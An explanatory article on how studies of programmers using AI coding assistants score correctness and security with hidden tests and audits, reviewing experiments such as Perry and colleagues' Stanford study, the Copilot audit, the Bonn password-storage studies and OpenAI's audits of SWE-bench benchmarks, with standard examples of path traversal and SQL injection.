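# Hidden tests and security audits in studies of programmers who use AI code

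## What hidden tests and audits measure

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write computer code for a person, who decides whether to keep it. Researchers have run a number of experiments on how well people make that decision. Usually, programmers solve tasks with an assistant, and the researchers then score the finished code using tests or a security inspection that the programmers never saw. The tests, or the rubric for the inspection, are the hidden key that determines whether a program counts as correct or secure. Many studies compare an assisted group with a control group that works without the assistant. Researchers can see where participants' trust was misplaced by comparing the scores with what participants believed about their code and how they checked it. Most of the published experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so an error rate from one of them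 is hard to interpret without the model and the date.

### Assistants, tests and audits

Completion tools propose the next few lines as the programmer types in the editor, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot started this way in June 2021. The programmer has little code to judge at a time, in a program they are writing and mostly know. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini takes a request in words and returns a whole function or file. The programmer then has to follow code whose structure they did not choose and consider whether the request left something out. A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, while the programmer gives instructions and reviews the results. The programmer may have to review changes across many files, along with the agent's report of which tests passed, and can approve them all without reading any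 of the code.

Programmers commonly check their work with unit tests, short pieces of code that each run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Unit tests are good at establishing functional correctness, meaning whether the code does what the task asks. Security is harder to test because an attacker picks the input when exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw that lets them make the program do something it should not. Researchers therefore use security audits, in which an expert inspects the code for vulnerabilities, sometimes with the help of automatic scanners. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently review every submission, then ran two scanners in case the reviewers had missed something. Auditors often label what they find using the Common Weakness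 Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the MITRE organisation.

### Why the key is hidden

A task from an experiment at Stanford University makes the case for hiding the key. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, provided that the file lies inside a folder called "/safedir". A natural first attempt would be:

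```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function rejects any path that doesn't start with the name of the permitted folder. Most people would test it with one file inside the folder and one outside, and both tests would pass.

| Path | Right outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | open | opens |
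| /etc/passwd | refuse | refuses |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refuse | opens a file outside the folder |
| /safedir/link, where "link" points to /etc/passwd | refuse | opens a file outside the folder |

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". The third path passes the check because it begins with the right characters, but it leads out of the permitted folder to a Unix system's list of user accounts. The fourth path uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. MITRE's catalogue lists this weakness as *CWE-22*, "path traversal". The fix is to work out where the path really leads and then check that location. Perry and colleagues scored a function as correct if it opened files in the folder, and as secure only if it also blocked both ways out, so the function above is correct but insecure.

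If participants had seen all four rows of the table, they or the assistant would have revised the function until it passed all four. A line rejecting this one link by name would have been enough to pass the last row, but it would not have blocked any other link. Programmers and assistants write code to pass the tests they can see, so passing those tests is weak evidence that the code handles other inputs correctly.

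Tests that people write for their own programs can also miss faults caused by gaps in their knowledge. Somebody who has never heard of symbolic links may write code that mishandles them, and will not test for them either. A key written by someone else can catch such a fault, but only if that person knows about it and is careful enough to include it.

Researchers can keep the scoring key hidden and still tell participants what the study is about. Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were security-related, and Jost and colleagues asked everyone to pay attention to security. Such reminders probably make people more careful than they are on an ordinary working day. They also make it harder to attribute insecure code in these two studies to participants not knowing that security mattered.

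### Score, confidence and effort

Besides scoring answers against the key, the studies record stated confidence, usually by asking participants to rate how far they agree that their answer is correct or secure. Many also record verification effort, which is anything a person does to check code, including reading, running, testing, editing, searching or asking for a review.

Correctness, test runs and confidence are separate measures, and none can replace another. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave people five AI suggestions for a function that finds the most frequent pair of letters in a string and settles ties alphabetically. Three participants submitted code that handled ties incorrectly and did not notice. One had never run it. The other two had each run one suggestion on the single input supplied, and missed that the input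 contained a tie. A count of test runs would rightly record that those two checked their code, but the check would not have reassured someone who knew to look for ties. The researchers also asked participants separately how confident they were about inputs they had seen and inputs they had not. This distinction is sensible because a person can have good reason to be confident about the inputs they have seen but not about the rest.

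Effort is the hardest of the three to observe. Researchers infer it from traces, such as how long a window stayed in front or how far the final code differs from the assistant's suggestion. Heavy editing may have removed a flaw, or may equally have introduced one.

Participants are overconfident when they believe their code is better than its score on the hidden key. Group averages can't show that an assistant made people overconfident, even if the assisted group is more confident than the control group and its code is worse. For example, two groups of ten people might rate from 1 to 5 how sure they are that their code is secure. In the assisted group, five people wrote secure code and gave a 5, and five wrote insecure code and gave a 3, the neutral midpoint. In the control group, eight wrote secure code and two did not, and all ten gave a 3. The assisted group has higher average confidence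 (4 against 3) and fewer secure programs (50% against 80%), yet nobody with insecure code claimed that it was secure. Moreover, only the assisted participants could tell secure code from insecure code.

To identify overconfident people, a researcher has to compare each person's belief about their performance with their actual score. Ferdowsi and colleagues did this by comparing each participant's view of their own success with the correctness of the code they submitted. Perry and colleagues did it only in part, by averaging ratings separately for secure and insecure answers. Rating scales are also hard to score because "agree" doesn't correspond to a known percentage. A stated probability is easier to score, but one wrong answer still proves little. Someone who says they are "80% sure" should be wrong one time in five, and checking this takes many judgements from the same person.

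### False approval and false rejection

Some experiments ask participants to judge programs whose quality the researcher already knows, rather than write their own. The false approval rate is the share of faulty programs that participants accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound programs that they reject. Some papers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, but usage varies. Ferdowsi and colleagues count it as under-reliance when a participant runs out of time before finishing the check, even though the participant has not rejected the program.

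Suppose a judge reviews 100 programs, of which 40 are faulty, and accepts 24 of the faulty programs and 54 of the 60 sound ones. The false approval rate is 24/40, or 60%, and the false rejection rate is 6/60, or 10%. Of the 78 programs the judge accepted, 24, or about 31%, are faulty. Accepting every program unread would have made that share 40%, so the review lowered it by only about 9 percentage points.

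Now give the same judge the output of a better assistant, with 10 faulty programs in 100. At unchanged error rates the judge accepts 6 of the 10 faulty programs and 81 of the 90 sound ones, and about 7% of the accepted programs are faulty. In general, if *b* is the share of programs that are faulty, *F* the false approval rate and *R* the false rejection rate, then the faulty share of what the judge accepts is

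*bF* / (*bF* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *R*)).

| Per 100 programs | 40 faulty, same judge | 10 faulty, same judge | 10 faulty, everything accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs accepted | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Sound programs accepted | 54 | 81 | 90 |
| Sound programs rejected | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty share of accepted programs | 31% | 7% | 10% |

A better assistant can thus reduce harm even when people's judgement stays the same or gets much worse. In the last column, the judge has stopped checking the code and the false approval rate has risen from 60% to 100%, yet the accepted code is still much less likely to be faulty than it was with the weaker assistant. A fall in the number of faults that reach users is therefore no evidence that people have become better at catching them. Similarly, a high false approval rate measured with a weak model does not show how much faulty code people accept from a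 strong one.

The calculation assumes that the number of programs and the false approval rate stay the same. If the better assistant leads people to produce four times as many programs, the same judge again accepts 24 faulty ones. The false approval rate may also rise, because an assistant that has stopped making crude mistakes may leave mainly subtle ones, which the same judge would miss more often. As faults become rarer, the rate becomes harder to measure, because with 10 faulty programs, one changed verdict moves it by ten percentage points.

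### From copied code to Copilot

Programmers were copying code from strangers well before language models could write it. Much of that code came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, often with code that can be pasted directly. In a magazine article, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*, that tested whether this practice makes apps less secure. They gave 54 people with some Android experience, mostly students, four programming tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third had books, and a fourth could choose any source. The instructions did not mention security, although two of the tasks hinted at it.

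Participants who used Stack Overflow solved 67% of the tasks, compared with 40% for those who used the official documentation. But only 51.4% (18 of 35) of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions were secure, compared with 85.7% (18 of 21) in the documentation group. The groups were almost equal in size, and each produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions than the documentation group, but also 14 more that worked and were insecure. Scoring only whether the code worked would have shown a clear gain from Stack Overflow and missed the difference in security.

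Acar and colleagues also asked participants whether they were confident of having the right answer. These ratings agreed moderately with the functional score, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The question was about function, so the ratings don't show whether participants thought their code was secure. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had considered security in 60% of tasks, but they had mentioned it in only 21% while thinking aloud as they worked. At least one participant used an insecure snippet knowingly rather than out of misplaced trust, remarking, "I know this is a very bad idea."

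For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues searched Android apps for code copied from Stack Overflow. According to Perry and colleagues, 15.4% of the apps contained such code, and 97.9% of those had vulnerabilities.

Copilot suggests code in the editor without a request from the programmer. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) audited its August 2021 preview version without human users. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a careless continuation could introduce a particular weakness from the CWE, and requested up to 25 completions for each. CodeQL, a scanner, or the researchers themselves then checked the 1,689 resulting programs for the weakness in question. About 40% had it, as did 39% of the suggestions that Copilot ranked highest and offered by default. Three of the unfinished programs tested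 for path traversal, the weakness in the file-access function above, and the top suggestion was vulnerable in all three.

Copilot's model produced the most likely continuation of the code before it, which isn't necessarily the best one. For example, in a database task that Pearce and colleagues tested, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable. When they added a securely written database function to the same file, no completions were vulnerable. When they made that function insecure, all but one were.

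Pearce and colleagues got the 40% figure by testing Copilot in scenarios where mistakes are likely, which pushes the figure up. They also looked for only one weakness per scenario and treated unfinished code as secure when they were unsure, which pushes it down. The figure is therefore not the share of Copilot's code that is insecure in daily use. They did not check whether the programs worked or compare Copilot with human programmers. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tried to make that comparison in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They had Copilot write code at 152 places where human developers had once written a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the flaw in about 33% of cases and wrote the later fix in about 25%. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as the humans, but the comparison favours Copilot because it includes only cases where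 a human had introduced a vulnerability.

For the question of trust, the larger gap is that nobody in the audit had to accept or refuse the code. In the terms of the worked example, Pearce and colleagues measured the share of faulty programs, 40 in 100, but neither of the judge's two error rates. NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code* reports their view that experienced programmers would catch such errors on review, while inexperienced ones might not. Earlier work on copied code gives this only weak support. The 14 professionals in Acar and colleagues' experiment got more of the four tasks working than the other participants, 2.8 on average against 2.1, but their solutions were hardly more secure (69% against 66%).

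## How the answer key is made and where it can be wrong

A hidden answer key can pass a faulty program or fail a sound one, and either error distorts what a study reports about trust. If a participant writes sound code, checks it properly and says she is confident in it, but the key wrongly fails it, the researchers will count her as overconfident. If the key omits a vulnerability that is in the code, a participant who trusted the code without ever thinking about security will appear to have been right.

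### Tests, audits and automatic tools

A website's registration form, for example, has to save each new user's password. The careless way is to save it in plain text, so that anyone who steals the database can read it. The accepted way is to save only a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Before hashing the password, the program adds a salt, a random value that differs from user to user, so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

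A simple test suite for the form would register a user and check that the data reached the database. A program that stores passwords in plain text would pass. Tests can also fail a sound program if they depend on a detail of the solution their author had in mind, such as the name of a function.

Fuzzers and sanitizers check a program while it runs. A fuzzer feeds the program large numbers of varied inputs, rather than a fixed list, and records crashes and warnings. A sanitizer adds checks to the program that report an error when, for example, the program reads memory beyond the end of a list. These tools help find memory errors in languages such as C, but only in code that the inputs cause to run. Saving a password in plain text causes no crash, so neither tool would report it. The faults they report are usually real, though an attacker may not be able to exploit a given crash.

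Static scanners compare code with a set of rules without running it. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated*, chose this method for a system that automatically scores human and generated programs. They wanted repeatable results, and noted that manual review is laborious and that a language model acting as judge may hallucinate. They used Ruff, a Python code checker with more than 800 rules. A scanner gives the same result every time, but it misses any weakness it has no rule for. Egli and Balebako acknowledge that static analysis also ignores context, which leads to false alarms. For instance, a rule that flags every use of the old hash function MD5 will catch a program that uses it to protect passwords, which is unsafe because MD5 is so fast that an attacker can try guesses very quickly. But the rule will also flag a program that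 uses MD5 to look for accidental duplicates among a user's own photos, which is harmless.

Auditors usually work from a list of weaknesses, and weaknesses outside the list don't affect the score. Jost and colleagues started with the top ten in the CWE's list of most dangerous weaknesses, dropped six that did not suit their task, and added cryptographic failures, for a total of five. Auditors also differ in skill, and Egli and Balebako cite research that found manual review to be highly variable in its effectiveness. An auditor can also raise a false alarm by recording a flaw that no attacker could reach.

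For qualities that are hard to test, such as whether code is easy to maintain, researchers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A person then marks the programs against it, or a language model does, as in one experiment with coding agents. Human markers may interpret the criteria differently from one another. A model can mark every program cheaply, but it may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code, or report faults that do not exist.

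### From findings to a score

When two auditors rate each program independently, researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the auditors agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their number of "insecure" verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose each auditor calls 10 of 100 programs insecure, and both flag five of the same programs. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Although the auditors agree on 90% of all programs, they agree on only five of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

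The auditors then resolve their disagreements, usually by discussion, as the two reviewers for Jost and colleagues did. Discussion corrects careless mistakes but also hides which programs were hard to judge, so a kappa is informative only if the researchers calculate it before the discussion. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since both auditors may have missed the same flaw.

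Researchers also have to decide how secure an answer must be to count as a success. Perry and colleagues rated answers as secure, partially secure or insecure, and which group does better can depend on whether partially secure answers count as successes.

Studies of password storage at the University of Bonn, which predate AI assistants, show that the number of programs judged secure can depend on the cut-off. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) introduced a seven-point scale. A program earned a point each for hashing the password, salting it, producing a long enough hash, repeating the hash enough times to slow an attacker down, using a hash function that needs a lot of memory, generating the salt at random and making the salt long enough. A program counted as secure if it scored at least 6. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password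 Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), a larger follow-up with 40 students, kept the scale but added a looser measure that counted any hashed password as secure, even without a salt. Twelve students' programs were secure on the looser measure and nine on the stricter one.

The cut-off matters more when comparing the study's two web frameworks, which are bodies of ready-made code that programmers build applications on. Half the students used Spring, which includes functions for secure password storage, and half used JavaServer Faces, which does not. Among the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 7 of the 10 using Spring and 5 of the 10 using JavaServer Faces met the looser standard. On the stricter one, the Spring count is still 7, but the JavaServer Faces count falls to 2, because two programs used unsalted hashes and a third fell half a point short. Changing only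 the cut-off therefore widens the gap between the frameworks from 20 percentage points to 50.

### Programs that do not work

Some participants hand in programs that do not work, and researchers must decide whether to include them in the security results. Their choice can reverse the finding. In the invented figures below, 50 people in each of two groups attempt the same task.

| | Group A | Group B |
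|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 45 | 30 |
| Working and secure | 18 | 15 |
| Working and insecure | 27 | 15 |
| Secure share of working programs | 40% | 50% |
| Secure and working, as a share of all participants | 36% | 30% |

Group A looks worse among working programs (40% against 50%) and better among all participants (36% against 30%). Both comparisons are correct. The first covers only code that somebody might release, while the second gives the chance that a person who takes on the task ends up with a program that is both usable and secure.

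Comparing only the working programs has another drawback. Random assignment makes the two groups of 50 similar, but the 45 people who finished in group A may still differ from the 30 who finished in group B. Suppose group A had an assistant that enabled 15 weaker programmers to finish. If the other 30 wrote 15 secure programs, as in group B, then the extra 15 people wrote 3 secure programs and 12 insecure ones. The assistant would have made nobody's working program less secure, yet the secure share of working programs would have fallen from 50% to 40%. It would also have added 12 insecure programs that people could use, much as Stack Overflow did in the experiment by Acar and colleagues.

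Naiakshina and colleagues scored security even when the registration form did not work, because they were interested only in how students stored passwords. Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 12 (60%) wrote secure code, but two of those 12 programs did not work. Of the 13 working programs, 10 (77%) were secure, so 50% of the 20 students wrote a program that was both working and secure.

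Egli and Balebako run a security check only on code that has passed its functional tests. They tried their system in late 2025 on five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and planned to have each model solve 13 exercises 60 times. Of the 3,900 planned programs, 2,615 (67%) produced the right output and went on to the scanner. Some models never solved certain exercises, so more of the scanned programs came from the easier exercises and the more reliable models. Some failures had little to do with programming ability, such as when a program expected a file that did not exist or printed a sentence instead of a result.

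The human programs used for comparison all worked, but Egli and Balebako had chosen them from published solutions, many by high-ranking competitors. They therefore treat the comparison as a trial of the method and draw no conclusion about whether people or models write safer code. They insist that people and models should get identical instructions, because extra guidance for either would bias the results. The scanner found few security problems, and these tended to cluster in particular exercises, whichever model had written the code. If that pattern holds more widely, two user studies could report different vulnerability rates just because they set different tasks.

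### What participants are told

The Bonn researchers designed their password studies mainly to find out what happens when nobody mentions security. Students had up to eight hours in a laboratory to write the registration form for a university social network, and they could use the internet freely. Half of them, the prompted group, were told to store passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. In the 2018 study, which reused the results of 18 students from the year before, 14 of the 20 prompted students tried to protect the passwords, and 12 succeeded by the looser measure. Two unprompted students tried, and neither succeeded. The difference in attempts is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple tests).

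Afterwards, eight of the unprompted students reported that they had not known passwords need hashing and salting. Three said that getting the form to work had mattered more to them. Two believed they had stored the passwords securely, although Naiakshina and colleagues found no protection in their code. Another student, who had tested his form by hand, wrote, "I should have covered everything." His tests had worked but did not check how the password was stored. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports similar overconfidence among developers, who stored passwords insecurely but thought they were following best practice.

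Asking people what they would have done without a security instruction is a poor substitute for not giving that instruction to some of them. Of the 14 prompted students who believed they had stored passwords securely, nine said they would have done so without the instruction. In the unprompted group, only 2 of 20 tried to store passwords securely.

Prompting also changed how students used copied code. All 12 secure programs contained security code copied from the web, which complicates the earlier evidence that copying from Stack Overflow makes programs less secure. One prompted student and one unprompted student each copied code from a tutorial that stored passwords in plain text. The prompted student then looked for a hashing library and scored 6 points, while the unprompted student left the code as it was. Copying seems to have helped only the students who were looking for secure code.

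The unprompted students may not have cared about password security because the users were imaginary. Of the 28 students without a secure program, 15 said they would have written one for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up company and hired 43 freelance programmers for a similar job. They accepted only working code and asked any freelancer who stored passwords in plain text for something more secure. As with the students, prompting had a statistically significant effect, and the freelancers' solutions were comparable in quality to the students'. Some freelancers whose first submissions were insecure claimed they would have stored passwords securely without being told to.

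Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the job with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Of the 22 freelancers prompted about security, 15 (68%) submitted secure work, compared with 5 of the 21 who were not prompted (24%). The researchers concluded that hiding the study did not have a large effect, although samples of this size could miss a moderate one. In these experiments, knowing about the study seems to have mattered much less than an instruction about security.

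To write secure code, programmers must notice that a task calls for it and know how to do it. When the instructions mention security, the study measures only whether they know how. This design suits a study of whether an assistant helps people who already want secure code, but it is wrong for measuring how careful people are when nobody reminds them. Suppose an assistant always hashes and salts passwords. Among students who got no reminder, like those in Bonn, it could raise the secure share from zero to nearly 100%. Among reminded students, 60% of whom succeeded without it, the gain could be at most 40 percentage points. A reminder may also hide the harm if an assistant leads people to stop thinking about security. Perry and colleagues and Jost and colleagues both reminded participants about security, so their results apply best to programmers who already have it in mind.

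Researchers can also accidentally prompt participants to think about security. In a pilot for the first Bonn study, the closing questionnaire asked about password storage, and some unprompted students went back and secured their code. Naiakshina and colleagues kept the questions in the main study but logged any later changes. A narrow task may also act as a hint. In an earlier online experiment with 307 GitHub users, one short exercise was to complete a single function for storing login details. Only 17.4% stored the password in plain text, although nobody had asked them to consider security. These users were more experienced than the students, so the short task explains at most part of the difference.

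### Errors in published test suites

Few user studies report how often their own answer key was wrong. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring models without human participants. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that someone reported in an open-source Python project. The model writes a fix, which is checked by hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Three experts reviewed every task before the benchmark came out in 2024.

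OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

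The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and tests that reject correct solutions are bound to be common among such tasks. The percentage corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not choose. Choosing tasks that a model fails is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since a model tends to pass those. OpenAI has an interest in finding tests that reject correct code, because it sells coding models and such tests make them look worse. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

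OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts would miss any faults there.

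This audit found lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers reported them in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Subtracting the lower count of broken tasks leaves 72.6% of the public tasks, but the best models passed 80.3%, so some of their passes must have come on tasks that the reviewers considered broken.

These error rates probably don't carry over to user studies. Developers on real projects wrote the benchmark tests, each to check one specific change, while researchers running a user study can write tests for that study and try them out first. But a user study may have only a handful of tasks, so one bad test can affect a large part of the results.

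If a faulty key is wrong equally often in both groups, it mostly shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose 80% of the assisted group's programs and 60% of the control group's are sound, and the key wrongly fails a quarter of the sound programs in each group. The scores become 60% and 45%, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 15. If the key makes these errors only in the assisted group, perhaps because the assistant often uses a different function name from the one the tests call, both groups score 60% and the assistant's measured benefit disappears.

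An assistant may also have been trained on an answer key that is hidden from the participants. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks, evidently because the material had been in its training data. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. The same problem could arise if a team repeats an older user study with its published tasks and a 2026 model. The assistant might do well because its training data included the answers, and the participants' trust in it would then look more justified than it would be on unfamiliar work.

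## The Stanford experiment: five security tasks with and without an AI assistant

Perry and colleagues had 47 people solve short programming tasks, gave 33 of them an AI assistant, and audited everyone's code for vulnerabilities. They posted a preprint in November 2022 and published a revised version in 2023. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The assisted group had a smaller share of secure answers on four of the five tasks. But the groups were small, and the published statistics are weaker evidence for the word "significantly" than the abstract suggests.

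### Participants, tools and tasks

The researchers recruited 54 people from two large US universities and four companies, and gave each a $30 gift card. Seven quit or failed a screening question about reading a loop. Of the remaining 47, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals, and 62% had programmed for five years or less. The assisted group had 33 members and the control group only 14, so a single control participant changes that group's results by about seven percentage points. About 30% of each group had taken a security class (10 of 33 and 4 of 14). Six of the seven professionals were in the assisted group.

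The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Participants typed a request into a separate panel and could copy the output into their editor. They could also change the output's length and its temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Codex continued whatever text it received, so participants often got better results by writing the first line of a function than by asking for the function in plain English.

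Both groups had two hours and could run their code and use a web browser, so control participants could read documentation or copy from Stack Overflow. The experiment therefore measures what the assistant adds to web search. It provides little evidence about how programmers with the assistant compare with those working from memory.

Everyone received six tasks in random order, but the researchers analysed only five. The sixth asked for a JavaScript function that displays a user's text in the browser window. Many people showed the text in a pop-up box or printed it to the developer console, where it can do no harm, and the researchers decided afterwards that the task's wording had been too vague. Some participants used the assistant to insert the text into the web page itself, and none of them removed code that an attacker might have hidden in it.

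Two raters marked every answer for correctness and security. Their agreement on security (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.68 on the signing task to 0.88 on the folder task. Three of the researchers met to settle disagreements by majority vote. Two researchers also watched all the screen recordings to trace each mistake to the assistant, the internet or the participant. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that this involved some subjective judgement.

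The table below gives the security ratings from the revised version, with participant counts calculated from the published percentages. It leaves out partially secure answers and answers the raters could not judge, usually because the code did not run or was missing.

| Task | Secure, assisted | Secure, control | Insecure, assisted | Insecure, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 17 (52%) | 2 (14%) |
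| Signing (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted folder (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) | 24 (73%) | 7 (50%) |
| SQL (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) | 12 (36%) | 3 (21%) |
| Number formatting (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) | 11 (33%) | 6 (43%) |

### Encryption and signing

In the encryption task, participants had to write one function that encrypts a string with a given key and another that decrypts it. A secure answer had to use a sound cipher and authenticate the message by attaching a short tag that reveals tampering. An answer with a sound cipher but no tag counted as partially secure, and one with a trivial cipher, such as swapping each letter for another, counted as insecure.

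Among assisted participants, 52% wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of the control group. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference, was 0.017. Assisted participants were also more likely to use a trivial cipher (p = 0.018). The obvious test, encrypting a message and checking that decrypting it returns the original, can't distinguish a letter-swapping cipher from a strong one. Correct code came from 67% of assisted participants and 79% of the control group.

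One assisted participant had a doctorate, 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class. This participant received code that used AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that produces an authentication tag. The code encrypted the message properly but did not return the tag, so the participant assumed it was unnecessary and submitted the answer.

In the signing task, participants wrote a function that signs a message using ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, and an attacker who can predict that number can work out the signing key. Only one of the 33 assisted participants wrote a fully secure answer, compared with three of the 14 in the control group (p = 0.039). The raters judged no answer insecure, but most were only partially secure because they used a poor source of randomness, which came with the library the participant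 had chosen. The assistant often suggested libraries that are described as insecure in their own documentation. Participants with secure answers either derived the secret number from the message and the key, which needs no randomness, or used a library the assistant was unlikely to suggest.

The raters could not judge 12 of the assisted answers and 2 of the control answers on this task, so part of the gap in secure answers comes from a difference in how many answers were finished. Among the answers they could judge, 1 of 21 was secure in the assisted group and 3 of 12 in the control group.

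Another programmer, who had 44 years of experience but had never taken a security class, received a correct but insecure signing function that lacked an import statement. He used the error messages to work out which library to import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. He checked the code more than many participants did, but his tests covered only whether the function signed messages, and a signature made with a predictable number still verifies.

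### The restricted folder

The third task was the file-access function for "/safedir", where a secure answer had to block both the two-dot path and the symbolic link. Of the assisted participants, 12% blocked both, compared with 29% of the control group. Chance could easily produce a gap this large with groups this size (p is about 0.17 on a standard test). Perry and colleagues report a significant difference for one of the two mistakes, the failure to handle links (p = 0.019).

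A participant with 12 years of programming experience asked the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns the file. The code worked but could open files outside "/safedir", which the task prohibited. The participant noticed, added this restriction to the prompt, and asked again. The new function returned nothing unless the path started with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it.

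The participant had read the first answer carefully enough to see what was missing. The second answer contained the same check as the earlier example, which looks like the missing restriction but misses dots and links. A secure version first asks the operating system for the real location:

```python
import os

def open_file(path):
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([real, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
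        return None
    return open(real)
```

The call to "realpath" resolves the dots and follows any links. The next line compares whole folder names, which fixes another flaw in the accepted answer. That answer would allow a path such as "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" because the path starts with "/safedir".

Most participants who solved the task securely already knew about this step or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. If so, some of the harm came from participants missing information they would have found by searching, and tracing flaws in the assistant's code would not reveal that harm.

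### SQL injection

The fourth task asked for a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database table. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and there are two common ways to put a user's text into a command:

```javascript
// Joins the name into the command
db.query("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

// Prepared statement: sends the values separately
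db.execute("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

In the first version, a quotation mark in the name ends the text early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. An attacker can use this to run their own commands, which is called SQL injection. The second version keeps the name as plain data. The assistant sometimes wrote prepared statements but more often joined strings. Unlike the flaws in the earlier tasks, this one can show up in an ordinary functional test, because the name O'Brien makes the first version fail.

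In the text of their revised paper, Perry and colleagues report SQL injection flaws in 36% of assisted answers and 7% of control answers, or about 12 of 33 against 1 of 14 (p = 0.041). The table in the same version puts the control figure at 21%, or 3 of 14. The 7% matches the preprint's table, so it is probably left over from an earlier round of marking. The revised text also says that 64% of control answers, or nine, were correct, and the revised table reaches nine only by including three with injection flaws. With three flawed control answers instead of one, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.32. The flaw rate is still higher among assisted answers, but the difference is no longer statistically significant.

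### Formatting a number in C

The last task was to write a C function that turns a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". In C, the programmer must reserve memory for the text, and reserving too little can let the program overwrite other data. Codex had trouble with the task and often returned code in JavaScript or Go instead of C.

Fewer participants with the assistant wrote a fully correct function (15% against 21% without it), but more wrote one that at least printed the number or left out only the commas (36% against 14%). The two groups' code did not differ much in security, although the assisted group made significantly more integer overflow mistakes, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it. Some participants solved an easier version of the problem, which gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake.

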